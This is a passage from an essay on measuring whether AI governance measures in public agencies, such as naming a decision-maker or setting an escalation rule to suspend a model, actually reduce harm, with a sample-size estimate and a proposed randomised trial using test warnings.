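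A catalogue of governance failures will probably be harder to act on than a surgical checklist. A surgical team goes through its list with the patient in the room and can fix a problem immediately, but an official who finds that nobody can suspend a model may need a new contract, a change to the software and the agreement of three departments. Ontario's experience also suggests that if a regulator plans to publish how many organisations have completed a governance checklist, nearly all of them will say they have.

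### The missing before-and-after study

No published study appears to count an organisation's AI failures before and after it names a decision-maker or introduces an escalation rule. *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of 130 works, found an acute shortage of studies that test governance in advance or show that it reduces harm. The review also asserts that paperwork has a "near-zero correlation" with safety outcomes, which may be true but is hard to know when so few studies measure outcomes.

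Mumtaz and colleagues come closest, but they compared incidents that organisations had detected themselves with incidents they hadn't, not the same organisations before and after a change. They use the result to propose a four-phase governance framework, which they present as an implication of the gaps they found and don't claim to have validated.

Such a study is difficult because serious failures are rare. Suppose 4% of benefits offices have a serious failure each year and a good catalogue would halve that rate. Researchers would need about 1,140 offices that use the catalogue, and as many that don't, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Researchers studying surgery could draw on 200,000 operations from one province in six months, but no government has that many benefits offices.

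Incident counts can also be misleading. An office that repairs its escalation path will hear about more problems, so its recorded failures may rise even though its oversight has improved. Sidhu and colleagues point out that organisations define and report AI incidents differently, which makes comparing their counts unreliable.

A smaller trial could measure what happens between a warning and the response to it. A city with 40 offices could introduce a new escalation rule in a few offices at a time, in random order, and send each office invented warnings before and after the change. Researchers would record how long each warning took to reach someone who could suspend the model, and what that person did. New York State's auditors did something similar when they made test calls about New York City's law on hiring tools. The staff should not know which warnings are tests, and a third of the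 tests should describe problems that don't justify a suspension, because suspending the model after every complaint would not be an improvement.
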